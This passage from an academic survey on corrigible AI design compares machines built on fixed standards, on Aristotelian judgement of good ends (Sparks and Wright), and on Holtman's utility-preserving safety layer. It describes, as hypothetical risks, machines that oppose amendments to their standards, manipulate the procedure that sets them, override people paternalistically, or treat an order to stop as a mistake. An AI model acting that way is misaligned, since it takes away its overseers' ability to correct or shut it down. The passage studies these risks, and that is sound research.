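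The agreed standards stay fixed until people renegotiate them, and how a machine responds to renegotiation depends on how its designers state its aim. If it maximises compliance with the standards it started with, it has a reason to oppose amendments. If it follows whatever standards the agreed procedure currently produces, it accepts amendments but may gain by influencing the procedure, much as the system that served Bob's current preferences gained by changing them. The risk is smaller if the standards only set limits, because a machine can stay within limits without maximising anything. The paper offers a research agenda rather than a finished design, so it is hard to say which of these machines its approach would produce.

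Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks want machines to judge whether the ends people pursue are good. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), they call Russell's proposal an important step away from treating intelligence as skill at achieving given ends, but think he should have gone further. His machine will pursue pointless ends if people want them. They also think uncertainty plays an ad hoc role in his account, because he doesn't make clear exactly what kind of uncertainty the machine needs. They argue that if the machine's task is to respond to good reasons for adopting ends, it has to be uncertain about which ends are good, and that this uncertainty explains why it should consult people.

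Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, apply a version of this idea to Ebenezer, who neglects his friends and interests to accumulate money. A machine built on the economist's account of preferences checks whether he has misunderstood what he wants and, if he hasn't, helps him get richer. A machine that models people as Aristotle did assumes that his real objective is whatever is good for him, which is a moderate amount of money that leaves room for the rest of his life. In another example, Sherlock, an addict, believes that he should give up his drug but keeps using it. The first machine might conclude from his behaviour that he prefers the drug, while the second treats his judgement as a better guide than his behaviour and helps him stop.

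The Aristotelian machine seems right about Sherlock, who agrees with it. Ebenezer disagrees, and Sparks and Wright accept that correcting him looks paternalistic and threatens human control. They answer that people have evidence about the good that a machine lacks, because only people can have human virtues such as courage and compassion. They conclude that the machine can never simply ignore what people do or believe, but admit that this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. One compromise they consider is a thinner account of the good, on which the machine defers to people unless their decisions would harm others.

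Of all these designs, a machine that judges ends is the most likely to notice when people want something bad, but it also has the weakest reason to accept correction. Once it is confident about what is good, it may treat an order to stop as a mistake, which is Yudkowsky's problem of full updating. If what is good doesn't depend on what anyone wants, the machine's objective is also independent of the human.

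The designers still face the specification problem. They could have the AI learn from people they consider wise, but as Sparks and Wright point out, they might choose too few examples or the wrong ones. If they instead have it infer good ends from ordinary behaviour, it needs an account of how behaviour relates to the good, which is probably harder to get right than an account of how behaviour relates to preferences.

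### When the fixed part is wrong

All these designs keep something fixed, whether a ranking, a pattern of preferences, a rating rule, a set of norms or a standard for what counts as a good reason, as a defender of the circularity objection can point out. By Petersen's argument, a machine that judges its options must use some standard that it isn't currently revising. Whether this does harm depends on what the machine does when people discover that the fixed part is wrong.

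Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser so that it doesn't resist when authorised people change its goals. He proves that the layer works in a large set of environments without hostile forces, and shows that the machine has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. This is an advantage over Armstrong's indifferent robot, which had no such incentive. But if people later decide that the wrong person has the authority to make changes, this incentive could work against them.

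Even a fixed rule about accepting correction can do harm if it names the wrong person or defines correction badly. But such a rule is much shorter than an account of everything people want, and designers can test it on cases where they know the right answer. For example, they can easily tell whether a robot stopped when its owner said "stop", even though they may disagree about whether it should have helped Ebenezer.

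A mistake in the task also matters less if people can still switch the machine off and replace it. Nayebi's and Thornley's designs allow this when they work as intended, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake. Nayebi's ranking does not protect an owner who approves every request without reading it, however large its weights are.
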